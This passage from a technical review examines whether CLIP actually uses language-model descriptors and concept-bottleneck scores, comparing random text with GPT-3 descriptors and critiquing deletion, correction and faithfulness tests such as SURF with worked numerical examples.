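| The same random handful of GPT-3's descriptors for every class | 58.16% | 68.80% | 54.71% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 68.95% | 54.20% |

Random text produced all of the gain on ViT-B/32 and most of it on the other two models. On ImageNet alone, random text with ViT-B/32 reached 63.31%, slightly above the 63.12% reached with the real descriptors. On a dataset of car models, GPT-3's descriptors lowered accuracy from 58.54% to 57.08%, while random text raised it to 58.91%. Roth and colleagues suspect that similar cars received similar descriptions, which moved their class vectors too close together.

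The textures dataset, whose classes are themselves attributes such as "braided" and "scaly", is the best case for real descriptors. With ViT-L/14, GPT-3's descriptors raised accuracy there from 52.87% to 56.60%, while random text raised it only to 53.94%. But a handful of GPT-3's phrases, shared by all classes, reached 55.16%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on matching phrases to classes. Ordinary English about textures seems to help more than random text, even when it is the same for every texture.

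Some of GPT-3's lists describe the wrong object. For the A300, an airliner, it described what is evidently a camera, with "two lens ports" and "a mode dial". For the Tornado, a military jet, it described the weather. Accuracy on the aircraft dataset still rose from 24.99% to 26.94% with lists like these, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that the lists are sensible. Because the rise is averaged over all the aircraft, it also doesn't show that the camera description helped with the A300.

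### How averaging can help by itself

The rival explanation for the gain is prompt ensembling, the averaging of several prompts for the same class. An invented example shows how this can work without any evidence from attributes. Suppose that the similarity between a photo and a prompt is the sum of three terms:

φ = name + attribute + wording

The name term measures how well the photo matches the class name, and the attribute term measures how well the photo matches the descriptor. The wording term is an accidental effect of the exact text and differs from prompt to prompt. Separating these terms is a simplification, because the text encoder processes the prompt as a whole.

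In a hypothetical example, a photo of a strawberry has a name term of 0.250 for "strawberry" and 0.240 for "raspberry". The example sets all attribute terms to zero because the added text is random. The wording terms account for the remaining differences.

| Text added to the class name | Strawberry | Raspberry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| First random string | 0.256 | 0.235 |
| Second random string | 0.248 | 0.243 |
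| Third random string | 0.254 | 0.236 |
| Mean | 0.250 | 0.240 |

The plain prompt gives the wrong answer because its wording happens to favour raspberry. In the averages, the wording terms cancel and strawberry scores higher. If the wording terms were independent and of typical size σ, their mean over k prompts would be about σ/√k, which is less than a fifth of σ for 30 prompts. Real prompts for one class share much of their text, so their wording terms are partly the same and averaging removes less.

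If descriptors replace the random strings and each adds 0.002 to the strawberry score because the photo shows something red, strawberry wins by 0.252 to 0.240. If the descriptors were false and each subtracted 0.002, strawberry would still win, by 0.248 to 0.240. The attribute terms change the score, but the name term decides the result. Without the class names, the result would depend on the 0.002 attribute terms and on wording terms up to four times as large.

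The example shows how random text could help, but the actual mechanism may be more complicated. Roth and colleagues also added random noise directly to the class names' text vectors, with 30 samples per class, and found no notable benefit. The variation apparently has to pass through the text encoder. They also averaged 30 prompts from CLIP's hand-written list, such as "A tattoo of a" followed by the class name. Over eleven datasets, plain CLIP scored 55.01%, the hand-written prompts 55.58%, GPT-3's descriptors 56.05% and random text 56.31%. Averaging helped in each case, but the gain depended on the texts, and nobody has fully explained why.

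### Where real descriptors act differently

Roth and colleagues showed in further experiments that CLIP does not ignore the descriptors, despite WaffleCLIP's equal accuracy.

In one of them, they swapped whole lists between classes, so that each class kept its name but received the descriptors written for another. Average accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell to 55.03%, below the 57.34% without descriptors, so the wrong words did affect the output. Swapped lists probably did harm when random text did not because they move each class vector in a different direction, while text shared by all classes moves every vector in a similar direction and leaves the order of the classes mostly unchanged.

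Accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63% on satellite images but barely changed on birds (52.47% to 52.52%) or on breeds of cats and dogs (86.54% to 86.28%). Giving one bird species the descriptors written for another made no measurable difference. If albatross photos are labelled correctly just as often with a woodpecker's descriptors, the albatross's own descriptors can't be what usually produces the correct label.

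Roth and colleagues also counted how many individual predictions changed when they added text to the plain prompt. Real descriptors changed more predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. Some of these changes corrected mistakes and others introduced them. Roth and colleagues call the effects of real descriptors and random text "structurally different" and complementary. They don't think the meaning of the descriptors fully explains the difference, and they describe it as another form of structured noise.

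To show that random text and descriptors complement each other, they report a rise from 58.57% with random text alone to 60.21% with both. However, for most datasets, the prompts behind the higher figure also named a general category, such as "food". In a cleaner comparison in the supplement, using ViT-L/14, adding only descriptors raised the average from 68.95% to 69.53%, but results varied by about as much between repeated runs.

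By contrast, the meaning of the general categories clearly mattered. CLIP scored 84.66% on the food dataset with prompts such as "A photo of a food: a" followed by the name of the dish, and 79.41% when "breed" replaced "food". So CLIP does respond to the meaning of added text, at least when that text clarifies an ambiguous name. But every class in the dataset gets the same category word, so that word can't explain why CLIP chose one dish over another.

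Another of their experiments is weaker than it looks. They scored each class by its highest descriptor score instead of the average, reasoning that if the descriptors were informative, the best match should work well too. Over eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. But taking the highest of several noisy scores favours whichever class has a descriptor that happens to score high by chance, so accuracy could fall even if the descriptors were informative.

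### Removing the class name

Replacing the descriptors shows that CLIP can do without them, while removing the class name tests whether CLIP can classify images from the descriptors alone. When Gare and colleagues removed the class name, ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. They used RN50, which scored 55.3% with the class name alone. Roth and colleagues used the same image encoder but included "A photo of a" in every prompt. They measured 58.16% with the class name alone, 59.66% with the name and descriptors, and 60.12% with the name and random text.

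An accuracy of 15.5% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the descriptors carry some information. Some of this information may come from words closely tied to the class, which Roth and colleagues note are common in GPT-3's lists. Gare and colleagues conclude that accuracy gains from prompts with class names are not evidence of attributes in the image, and they want every study of descriptors to report accuracy without the names.

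Two older studies found much the same thing. *VL-Taboo* (Vogel, Shvetsova and colleagues, 2022) used attributes from two datasets annotated by people, so language-model errors could not affect the results. One dataset covers 50 kinds of animal and the other 200 species of bird. With class names alone, CLIP identified 92% of the animals and 51% of the birds. With attributes alone, it identified at most 40% of the animals, using 19 attributes, and 5% of the birds, using seven.

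Vogel and colleagues also calculated that a classifier making perfect use of the attributes would identify 99.9% of the animals from 19 attributes and 91% of the birds from seven. The descriptions therefore contained nearly enough information to identify every animal and bird, but CLIP failed to extract it. The animal test even favoured CLIP, because Vogel and colleagues used CLIP's scores to choose which of a class's attributes fitted each photo.

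Vogel and colleagues then compared prompts that had the correct class name and false attributes with prompts that had a wrong class name and true attributes. CLIP scored the prompt with the correct name higher in 97.5% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of attributes. Even with 19 false attributes after the animal's name, the figure was 98.8%. The wrong names were drawn at random, so most were probably of animals unlike the one in the picture. True attributes might matter more if the wrong name were that of a closely related species.

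CLIP's training may help explain why the name dominates. Vogel and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection assembled to resemble CLIP's training data, and found that most ImageNet class names appear between 100 and 100,000 times. CLIP was probably trained on many pictures captioned with the word "strawberry", so it could learn the label without inferring it from redness and seeds.

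In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models*, Buettner and Kovashka (2023) made smaller edits, deleting the adjectives from GPT-3's descriptors for ImageNetV2 or replacing them with random ones. A toucan's "large, brightly colored bill" might become a different kind of bill. This hardly affected accuracy. When GPT-3 had written one full sentence per class instead of a list, changing the adjectives lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. Replacing the class names with "an object" lowered it by up to 40.5 points. The edits left nouns such as "bill" in place, so the small effect of the adjectives doesn't show that the whole descriptor has no effect.

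### Is a bare phrase a fair test?

Removing the name may produce text that CLIP can't handle well. CLIP learned from captions, and people rarely caption a photo of a strawberry "green leaves". Low accuracy might then reflect the odd prompt rather than a lack of evidence in the descriptors.

The two older studies partly answer this, because their prompts named something even without the class. Vogel and colleagues began theirs with "a photo of a bird" or "a photo of an animal", and Buettner and Kovashka wrote "an object" in place of the name, but accuracy still collapsed. Buettner and Kovashka also showed that CLIP is sensitive to attributes. They used it to search about 14,300 image regions for 323 combinations of attribute and object, such as a red car. For 48.92% of the combinations, the top result had both the right object and the right attribute.

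Gare and colleagues answered the objection by using training images to reselect phrases from GPT-3's pool. They trained a linear classifier on the images' scores for the phrases and kept the five phrases with the largest weights for each class. Accuracy without class names rose from 15.5% to 19.4%. It reached 23.8% with a larger pool taken from two collections of visual attributes. When they removed the five-phrase limit and used 16 images per class for the selection, accuracy with the larger pool reached 45.5%.

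CLIP can therefore perform better with bare phrases than it does with GPT-3's own lists. But the selection method learned from 16,000 labelled images (16 for each of 1,000 classes), which GPT-3 did not have, so the comparison changes the supervision as well as the choice of phrases. A phrase can rank highly for "strawberry" because it separates those images in CLIP's embedding space, even if its meaning has nothing to do with strawberries.

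Gare and colleagues attribute the improvement to the selection rather than the vocabulary. This is right for the step from 15.5% to 19.4%, where the pool stayed the same, but not for the largest figure. With the limit removed and the same selection method, GPT-3's pool reached only 18.06%, against 45.53% for the larger pool, so the vocabulary accounts for more than 27 points. The 45.53% is also hard to interpret without a matching result for random strings, because a classifier trained on CLIP's scores for random strings reached 65.37% in another of their experiments.

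The better phrases made almost no difference once the class names were back in the prompt. Five selected phrases per class gave 59.53% accuracy, and GPT-3's lists gave 59.47%. Accuracy with class names therefore can't distinguish a list that works fairly well without them from one that works less well.

### Edits meant to correct a mistake

If a word in the prompt causes an error, changing that word should fix it. Gare and colleagues tried this on fruit in unusual colours, which CLIP often mislabels. For example, they suggest replacing "yellow" with "purple" in the attribute list for an unusually coloured lemon. Their early attempts brought only small gains and did not close the gap, and they do not claim to have validated the method. The gains may be small because CLIP associates the word "lemon" itself with yellow, in which case changing a nearby word would leave most of the problem.

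Menon and Vondrick had more success editing their wedding descriptors. After they changed the groom's clothes, the classifier recognised many more photographs of weddings from different cultures. But they also scored several versions of the list and chose "wedding" if any version beat the other classes. Extra versions give a class more chances to win, whatever the versions contain. Adding lists with irrelevant clothes would show how much of the improvement came from the extra chances.

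Their stronger evidence concerns names that CLIP had never learned. They added to 50,000 ImageNet images a few photographs of two things that became famous after CLIP was trained: the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. In the top ten results, searching by name found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures. Searching by GPT-3's descriptors found all of them. The names were of little use, so the words in the descriptors must have produced the matches. Two categories are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that descriptors matter most where the name gives CLIP little information.

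### Descriptors without repeated class names

Removing every class name shows whether descriptors are sufficient by themselves. They could fail that test and still help to decide between two classes that the name leaves nearly tied. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, designed a test for this case. Each class has one prompt with its name and m descriptors without it. Apart from a scaling factor, the score is

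s(c, x) = w · φ(name prompt, x) + (1 / m) · Σ φ(d, x), summed over the m descriptors

The name appears only once, so averaging many versions of it can't produce a gain. The weight w sets how much the name counts relative to the descriptors.

Ma and colleagues also developed a method for choosing the descriptors. For each photo, CLIP first uses the class names to shortlist likely classes. The method then picks phrases that match one shortlisted class better than the others on a few labelled reference images. For example, "sailing through the air" would help distinguish an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" would not, because it describes both.

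The table shows their results for ViT-B/32. GPT-3's original lists have up to 13 phrases, and the selected lists have five. The last column applies the same selection to a pool they label random, which apparently contains the kind of text that Roth and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Name alone | GPT-3's own lists | Selected from GPT-3's phrases | Selected from the random pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
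| ImageNet | 61.87% | 61.99% | 62.57% | 62.18% |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.74% | 55.09% | 55.48% | 55.22% |
| Birds | 51.69% | 51.79% | 53.80% | 52.31% |
| Satellite images | 40.92% | 43.31% | 49.89% | 40.82% |
| Places | 39.01% | 39.91% | 42.64% | 40.44% |
| Textures | 43.09% | 43.09% | 47.23% | 44.73% |
| Flowers | 62.81% | 62.97% | 66.37% | 66.12% |

GPT-3's own lists added less than a percentage point on every dataset except the satellite images, and they added nothing on textures. These figures favor the method, because Ma and colleagues report the accuracy at the best value of w for each dataset. A very large w turns the method back into the plain classifier, which uses only the class name, so the best value can hardly do worse than that classifier.

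The selected phrases did improve accuracy, and Ma and colleagues conclude that CLIP benefits from the meaning of descriptions if someone selects the right ones. The last column shows that support for this varies by dataset. On flowers, selection from the random pool raised accuracy by 3.3 points and selection from GPT-3's phrases by 3.6, so the labelled images account for nearly all of the gain. On satellite images, selection from the random pool brought no gain and selection from GPT-3's phrases raised accuracy by 9 points, so the meaning of the phrases probably mattered there. The other datasets fall in between, with a difference of only 0.4 points between the two pools on ImageNet.

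Ma and colleagues also set w to zero, which removes the name from the score. Accuracy on ImageNet was then 11.65% with lists from a different language model (Llama 3), 0.08% with random assignments of phrases, and 50.16% with their selected phrases. The last figure isn't comparable with the other two, because the selection was among only three classes that CLIP had already shortlisted by name, while random assignments scored about the same as guessing among all 1,000. Guessing among three candidates would be right at most a third of the time, so the selected phrases carried information, though they did worse than the name alone.

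When every prompt included the class name again, five selected phrases beat WaffleCLIP's 30 random ones on five of the seven datasets. On birds, they scored 55.89% against 52.38%. On ImageNet, the selected phrases scored 61.59%, less than the plain class name. The case for descriptors is therefore strongest on specialised datasets when labelled images guide the choice, and weakest on ImageNet when GPT-3's lists are used as written. Menon and Vondrick used the latter setting for their main example.

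### What prompt edits leave untouched

Editing a prompt can show whether a descriptor's words contribute to a class score, but it can't identify the features inside the image encoder that produced the image vector. None of these experiments included features derived from the model's internals, so they don't compare such features with externally generated attributes.

Prompt edits can't show that CLIP ignores an attribute. The text vector for "strawberry" was learned from captions of mostly red fruit, so it may lie partly along a direction that corresponds to red in images. A classifier given only the class name would then use colour to recognise strawberries, even if adding "red" to the prompt, deleting it or replacing it with random words such as "foot loud" never changed a label.

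## Deleting and correcting concept scores in a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, a tester can change the score for a concept such as "red" without changing the picture or the text. Testers usually either delete the scores that contribute most to a prediction or replace wrong scores with true ones.

### How the two interventions work

To test by deletion, the tester first ranks the concepts by their contribution to the class score. In a linear head, concept j contributes W(c, j) · a(j) to the score of class c. The tester then sets the concept scores with the largest contributions to zero and recomputes the class score. *FaCT* (2025) describes a common version, in which the tester deletes concepts from most to least important and records the target class's score at each step. A steep early fall is evidence that the top-ranked concepts matter to the prediction. Some testers also keep only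 the top concepts and check whether the prediction stays the same.

Correction needs labels for the concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's help by replacing some predicted concept scores with the labelled values, which made their bottlenecks substantially more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts. The rationale for the test, according to *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is that true values should improve a bottleneck's predictions if it relies on what its concepts mean.

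Correcting a concept score relies on the concept's name being accurate, but deleting the score does not. Suppose the score labelled "red" actually responds to cardboard punnets, and the classifier has learned to associate a high score with strawberries. If a tester sees a red apple and sets "red" to its true value, 1, the classifier moves towards "strawberry", and the prediction gets worse because the name was wrong.

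The result also depends on how the head was trained. Koh and colleagues compared heads trained on the true concept values with heads trained on the predicted ones. A head trained on predicted values can adapt to their quirks. If a predicted 0.7 usually means that a bone spur is present, the head learns to treat 0.7 as a clear yes, and a corrected value of 1 may be unlike any value in its training data.

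In the bird dataset, correcting all 112 attributes comes close to giving the head the species label, because the "true" values were set for each species. Koh and colleagues cleaned the noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even in photographs where the wing is out of view. The knee x-rays don't have this problem, because radiologists labelled each one separately.

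*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrected related concepts in groups and found that accuracy rose with each additional group. It interprets this to mean that the models use accurate concept information. The result fits that interpretation, but when all examples of a class share the same concept labels, each corrected group also narrows down the possible classes.

### Deleting the largest contributions

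Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, put a bottleneck on both sides of CLIP. One layer turns the image vector into scores for a list of phrases, and another turns the class name's text vector into scores for the same phrases. For ImageNet there are 4,751 phrases, all written by an OpenAI language model. The classifier sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the image's score for each phrase by the class's score for it, and adds up the five largest products:

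score(c) = constant · Σ I(j) · T(c, j) / (‖I‖ ‖T(c)‖), summed over the five phrases with the largest products

I(j) is the image's score for phrase j, and T(c, j) is class c's score for the same phrase. This classifier labels 81.74% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. The table shows its accuracy after Shi and colleagues removed some of the contributing concepts, or removed everything else.

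| Number of concepts | Largest removed | Random ones removed | Only the largest kept | Only random ones kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.91% | 74.51% | 47.44% | 18.34% |
| 2 | 31.62% | 62.48% | 70.73% | 36.15% |
| 3 | 12.87% | 47.80% | 79.16% | 54.91% |
| 5 | 3.86% | 22.08% | 81.72% | 76.42% |

The random control is strict because Shi and colleagues drew only from concepts that contributed positively to the prediction, and they estimate that each prediction has about ten of these. If there are exactly ten, a random draw of three includes at least one of the top three about 71% of the time. This helps explain why random removal lowers accuracy by 34 points, and it makes the further drop to 12.87% more impressive. On the bird dataset, removing the top three lowered accuracy from 76.46% to 7.58%, and removing three random contributors lowered it to 27.24%.

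Most of the vocabulary matters much less. When Shi and colleagues permanently removed all but the 2,000 highest-ranked ImageNet phrases, without retraining, accuracy stayed at 81.75%. Cutting the 370 bird phrases to 300, however, lowered accuracy to 68.43%.

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, ran a deletion test on a different kind of bottleneck, EZPC. It multiplies CLIP's image vector v and the class's text vector t by the same matrix A, which has one column A(j) per concept. The class score is a sum of products:

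score = Σ s(j), where s(j) = (v · A(j)) · (t · A(j))

The columns start as CLIP's text vectors for phrases from GPT-3. Training then adjusts them to reproduce CLIP's similarities, while a penalty keeps them close to the original vectors. In the deletion test, Ozdemir and colleagues subtracted the n largest terms from the class score for images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The score fell by an average of 0.031 for one concept, 0.082 for three, 0.126 for five and 0.226 for ten. Removing the top ten concepts changed the predicted class for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts.

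This control is easier to beat than the one Shi and colleagues used. On average, only about 490 of EZPC's 4,751 concepts contribute more than 0.01 to a prediction, so a random ten include about one of these. The comparison shows that the largest contributions matter more than typical ones, most of which are close to zero.

### Adding the right evidence

Shi and colleagues also tried to correct their bottleneck's scores. To label which phrases were true of each image, they used OWLv2, a network that detects objects from text descriptions. The most literal correction replaced all of an image's concept scores with ones and zeros from the detector, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.74% to 49.41%. Accuracy was almost as low, at 50.73%, when they kept the original scores for the detected phrases and set the rest to zero.

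They argue that this doesn't make the concept scores meaningless. The detector misses things, and replacing all the scores with ones and zeros discards their strength and gives the classifier unfamiliar inputs. They therefore tried a milder edit that added a fixed amount to the score of each detected phrase and left the other scores alone. The smallest of three amounts worked best, raising accuracy to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on birds. On ImageNet it corrected 41.08% of the errors and made 2.67% of the correct predictions wrong, but four times that amount lowered accuracy to 77.26%.

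As a control, they shuffled the phrases so that the edit raised the same number of scores, but for the wrong phrases. Accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and only 53.54% on birds. The gain therefore depends on raising the scores of the right phrases, which a deletion test can't establish.

The labels may still have revealed the class. For the training images, Shi and colleagues prompted the detector only with phrases from the list for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, every phrase they strengthened in a photograph of a strawberry came from the strawberry list, even if the detector was wrong about the picture. Shuffling the phrases removes both this hint and their meaning, so the control can't separate their effects. A better control would strengthen phrases from the true class's list that the picture doesn't show.

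The same problem is explicit in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), which uses sentences as its bottleneck. A vision-language model describes each picture in several captions, a filter removes class names, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. To find the concepts for a class, Cagliyan and colleagues hide phrases in the training captions and measure how much the class's score drops. They then group similar phrases and rank the groups by the total drop in score.

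The intervention added the true class's top-ranked concept to each test caption for the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset. Accuracy on these images rose from 60.6% to 72.8% for flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% for the small everyday images of CIFAR-100, and from 41.7% to 55.5% for birds.

The tester had to know the image's true class to choose the phrase, so the gains don't measure how well the classifier would do with help from a person who could see the picture but didn't know its class. Cagliyan and colleagues also chose phrases already known to affect the true class's score, and they didn't require the phrase to be true of the photograph. They report no control with random phrases or phrases from another class. If phrases from a rival class moved just as many images towards that class, this would show that the classifier responds to such phrases, but that the gain in accuracy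 came from the tester's knowledge of the label.

Still, this test could have failed, because the text classifier is a deep network, RoBERTa, and nobody could have calculated the effect of an added phrase from a table of weights.

### What a linear head guarantees

Take a class with three concepts, whose weights are 2, 1 and −1 and whose scores for some image are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The class score is

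2 · 0.8 + 1 · 0.5 − 1 · 0.3 = 1.8

Deleting only the first concept lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.2. Deleting only the second lowers it to 1.3, and deleting only the third raises it to 2.1. These results can be calculated from the weights and concept scores without running the test.

The objection to deletion tests is that a successful deletion shows that the head uses a concept's score, but not that the concept has the right name. A linear head adds up one term per concept, so setting a score to zero removes that term and leaves the others unchanged. The concepts are ranked by the same terms, so deleting the top n must lower the class score at least as much as deleting any other n. The names appear nowhere in this calculation. Deleting the first concept would leave a class score of 0.2 whether it was called "red", "market stall" or "drumming".

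*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) makes the related point that a concept intervention inside the model being explained shares parameters with the explanation. Here, the same weight puts a concept at the top of the list and determines what deleting it does.

In EZPC, the mean drop in the logit (the class score before its conversion into a probability) is by definition the average sum of the n largest terms. It has to rise with n, because the ten largest positive terms always add up to more than the five largest. Ozdemir and colleagues nevertheless count this steady rise as evidence that the concepts are causally involved. The flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change, does depend on the data. In the example above, deleting the first concept changes the prediction if the next-best class scores 1.5, but not if it scores 0.1. The flip rate thus measures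 how much of the winning class's lead comes from a few concepts.

The classifier of Shi and colleagues isn't quite linear, because it sums only the five largest products. When a tester deletes one of these, the sixth-largest takes its place. But some of their results were also guaranteed. If a tester keeps only the five concepts behind the winning score, the winning class's sum stays the same, and every other class's sum stays the same or falls, because no product is negative. The winning class must therefore still win, apart from any effect of rescaling the vectors. Accuracy on ImageNet was 81.74% before the other concepts were removed and 81.72% after, and accuracy on birds was 76.46% both times. The formula allows hardly any other outcome, though Shi and colleagues read the bird result as a sign that the five concepts capture most of the evidence.

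Deleting concepts can lower the class score even if their directions mean nothing. EZPC's class score can be written as v · (AAᵀ) · t, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If A consists of perpendicular directions of length 1, as many as there are numbers in v, then AAᵀ has no effect and the score is exactly CLIP's similarity. A randomly rotated set of axes meets this condition. A tester could attach GPT-3's phrases to those axes in any order and delete the ten largest terms, and the class score would still fall. The penalty that keeps EZPC's columns near their phrases is meant to prevent this, but the deletion test doesn't check whether it does.

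Some of EZPC's concepts look misnamed. For the cardinal, a red songbird, the leading concepts include "a red head" but also "heavy build" and "a pack of dholes", which are Asian wild dogs. Deleting the dhole concept would lower the cardinal's score by exactly the amount it contributes.

The size of the drop also depends on what value replaces the deleted score, and zero is not always neutral. If the first concept in the worked example has an average score of 0.7 across all images, replacing its 0.8 with that average leaves a class score of 1.6, whereas replacing it with zero leaves 0.2. Most of the concept's apparent importance would then come from something that nearly every image shares. *FaCT* found concepts that were active almost all the time in the early layers of ordinary image classifiers, and it repeated its deletion test with those concepts always kept.

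Deletion scores can still differ between methods. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) explained an ordinary ImageNet classifier in two ways, once with concept activations fixed in advance from language and once with learned ones. Accuracy was the same, but the deletion score, where higher is better, was 0.902 with the fixed activations and 0.507 with the learned ones. This is one of the few results that bear on both externally generated attributes and internally derived features, and it favours the ones tied to language. The gap may only mean that the learned concepts spread the evidence more evenly, so that no small group was indispensable. That would be a real difference between the explanations, but it wouldn't show that the language-based names were correct.

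### Which classifier the deletion describes

Ozdemir and colleagues call EZPC's explanations "faithful to the model's decision process by construction". This is true of EZPC because its class score is the sum of its concept terms. They also conclude from the deletion test that CLIP itself uses the concepts to make decisions, but the plain CLIP classifier is a different classifier and never computes the deleted terms.

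EZPC and CLIP predicted the same class for 92.92% of images in the 100-class ImageNet subset, 84.03% of the bird images, and 72.37% of images in the full ImageNet. For the other 27.63% of full ImageNet images, EZPC's terms explain a label that CLIP did not predict. Even where the labels match, EZPC may have reached them differently from CLIP.

Reproducing CLIP conflicts here with preserving the meaning of the concepts. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave more weight to reproducing CLIP, accuracy moved closer to CLIP's, but unrelated concepts began to appear among the top ten. The phrases' original text vectors best preserved their meaning, but using them without any training gave an accuracy of only 1.3% on the 80 classes otherwise used for training.

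The bottleneck of Shi and colleagues also differs from the model it starts from. When trained on each dataset, it reaches 81.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.9% for a plain linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Without that training, it recognises 36.3% of the bird images and CLIP recognises 62.3%, so an explanation of the bottleneck can't account for the images that only CLIP gets right.

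### Comparing the explanation with the original model

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose to test this gap directly. They consider deletion tests unreliable because it is unclear how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and because a deep network can behave unpredictably on the altered activations. Their measure, SURF, predicts the model's output from the explanation alone and measures the error, without deleting any concepts.

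The calculation is called a surrogate. For each class i, it multiplies the input's score for each concept by that concept's stated importance and adds the results:

ŷ(i) = Σ α(i, k) · p(i, k), summed over the concepts k listed for class i

Here p(i, k) is the concept's score and α(i, k) is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be this simple because a person reading the explanation has to make the same connection from the concepts to the answer. If that connection needs a second neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its answer.

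SURF measures the error over all classes in two ways:

logit error = average of |y(i) − ŷ(i)| over images and classes

probability error = ½ · Σ |p(i) − p̂(i)|, summed over classes and averaged over images

In the first formula, y(i) is the model's logit for class i. In the second, p(i) and p̂(i) are the probabilities from the model and the surrogate. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. They agree on the top class, but the probability error is ½ · (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The logit error is also needed because errors in the logits of unlikely classes can have little effect on the probabilities.

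EZPC reports a divergence from CLIP's probabilities of only 0.00008 on ImageNet, where 0 means identical, even though the two models give different labels to 27.63% of the images. Its training formula converts the raw similarities into probabilities without CLIP's usual rescaling, so two classes with similarities of 0.30 and 0.24 get 51.5% and 48.5%. If the reported figure uses the same formula, it would be close to 0 for almost any two sets of similarities.

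Faithfulness has no known correct value, so Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure, SURF, on three explanations whose faithfulness ranking they knew in advance. The first was perfect because it was the final layer of an image classifier, with the layer's weights as directions and importances. The second had random importances, and the third had random importances and directions. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score and the others worse ones. The table compares SURF with two earlier measures, ICE-Eval and C-SHAP-Eval. Agreement is the share of images for which the surrogate and the model choose the same class.

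| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval, agreement | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| ICE-Eval, agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE-Eval rebuilds the activation vector from the concept scores and passes it through the rest of the original model. It doesn't use the importances, so randomizing them doesn't change its result. C-SHAP-Eval doesn't use them either, and it trains a small network to rebuild the activations. That network did badly with the true directions but apparently learned to recover the right class from random ones. When the importances were randomized, SURF's agreement figure hardly changed, and only the error over all classes showed the damage.

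Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that extract concepts from a model's activations, with five concepts per class. On a classifier for 101 kinds of object, the sparse autoencoder did best, matching the model's top class 99.2% of the time, but it still had a probability error of 0.195. CRAFT matched the top class 90.6% of the time, with an error of 0.878. They conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

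That verdict depends on a strict standard. Five of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but SURF also tests what those concepts imply about images of other classes. SURF works only on a model's final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja tested ordinary supervised classifiers, not CLIP. But zero-shot CLIP also ends in a linear step, so a tester could compare EZPC's class scores with CLIP's in the same way.

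SURF still doesn't test whether the concepts are named correctly. Its sanity check randomises importances and directions, and the surrogate uses only numbers, so swapping the names "red" and "market stall" would change neither the SURF scores nor the deletion results. The same is true for a linear head on SAE latents.

### When the bottleneck is the deployed model

A developer can answer much of this by using the bottleneck in place of CLIP. Kumar and Ahuja exclude concept bottlenecks from their benchmark because a bottleneck is meant to replace the original model, so there is no second model for the explanation to misrepresent. If a clinic grades x-rays with a bottleneck, the concept scores produce the grades. The predictable effect of deleting a score is then an advantage, because the clinic can work out how any change to a score will affect the grade. Koh and colleagues contrast this with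 a network that predicts concepts on a separate branch, where overwriting a concept does not change the grade.

Shi and colleagues found that their classifier labelled a picture "barbershop" mainly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. Setting that concept to zero for the class corrected the prediction. Other pictures of a "barber chair" were mislabelled "barbershop" because the concept "a customer" counted more towards "barbershop". Making it count equally for both classes corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 but introduced two errors. They traced the imbalance to the language model that had supplied the training targets, where "a customer" was closer to "barbershop" (0.3618) than to "barber chair" (0.3070).

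That operator needs to know whether the score for "a sign that says barbershop" responds to signs, regardless of whether the original CLIP would have made the same mistake. An operator who deletes the score because the picture has no sign is assuming that its name is accurate. If the score responds to mirrors instead, the same edit will remove good evidence from the next picture. High accuracy doesn't show that the name is right, because bottlenecks with meaningful concepts only marginally outperformed ones with random concepts in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). To check the name, the operator would have to compare the scores for pictures with and without signs.

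## Whether a concept score measures what its name says

The head of a concept bottleneck model learns whatever weights produce the right classes, and it can do this even when the concept scores are misnamed or random.

### Recovering the image vector from random scores

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues explain how this works in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Suppose that a model's activation vectors have d numbers each but all lie in a subspace of only m dimensions. A flat sheet of paper in a room is similar: each point on it has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. Each activation vector a then equals Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. A random projection multiplies a by a matrix P whose K rows are random directions, which gives K meaningless concept scores:

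c = Pa = PUz

If K is at least m, it is almost certain that a matrix (PU)† exists that turns c back into z, so

a = U(PU)†c

If the original classifier multiplies a by weights W, a head that multiplies the concept scores by WU(PU)† produces exactly the same class scores.

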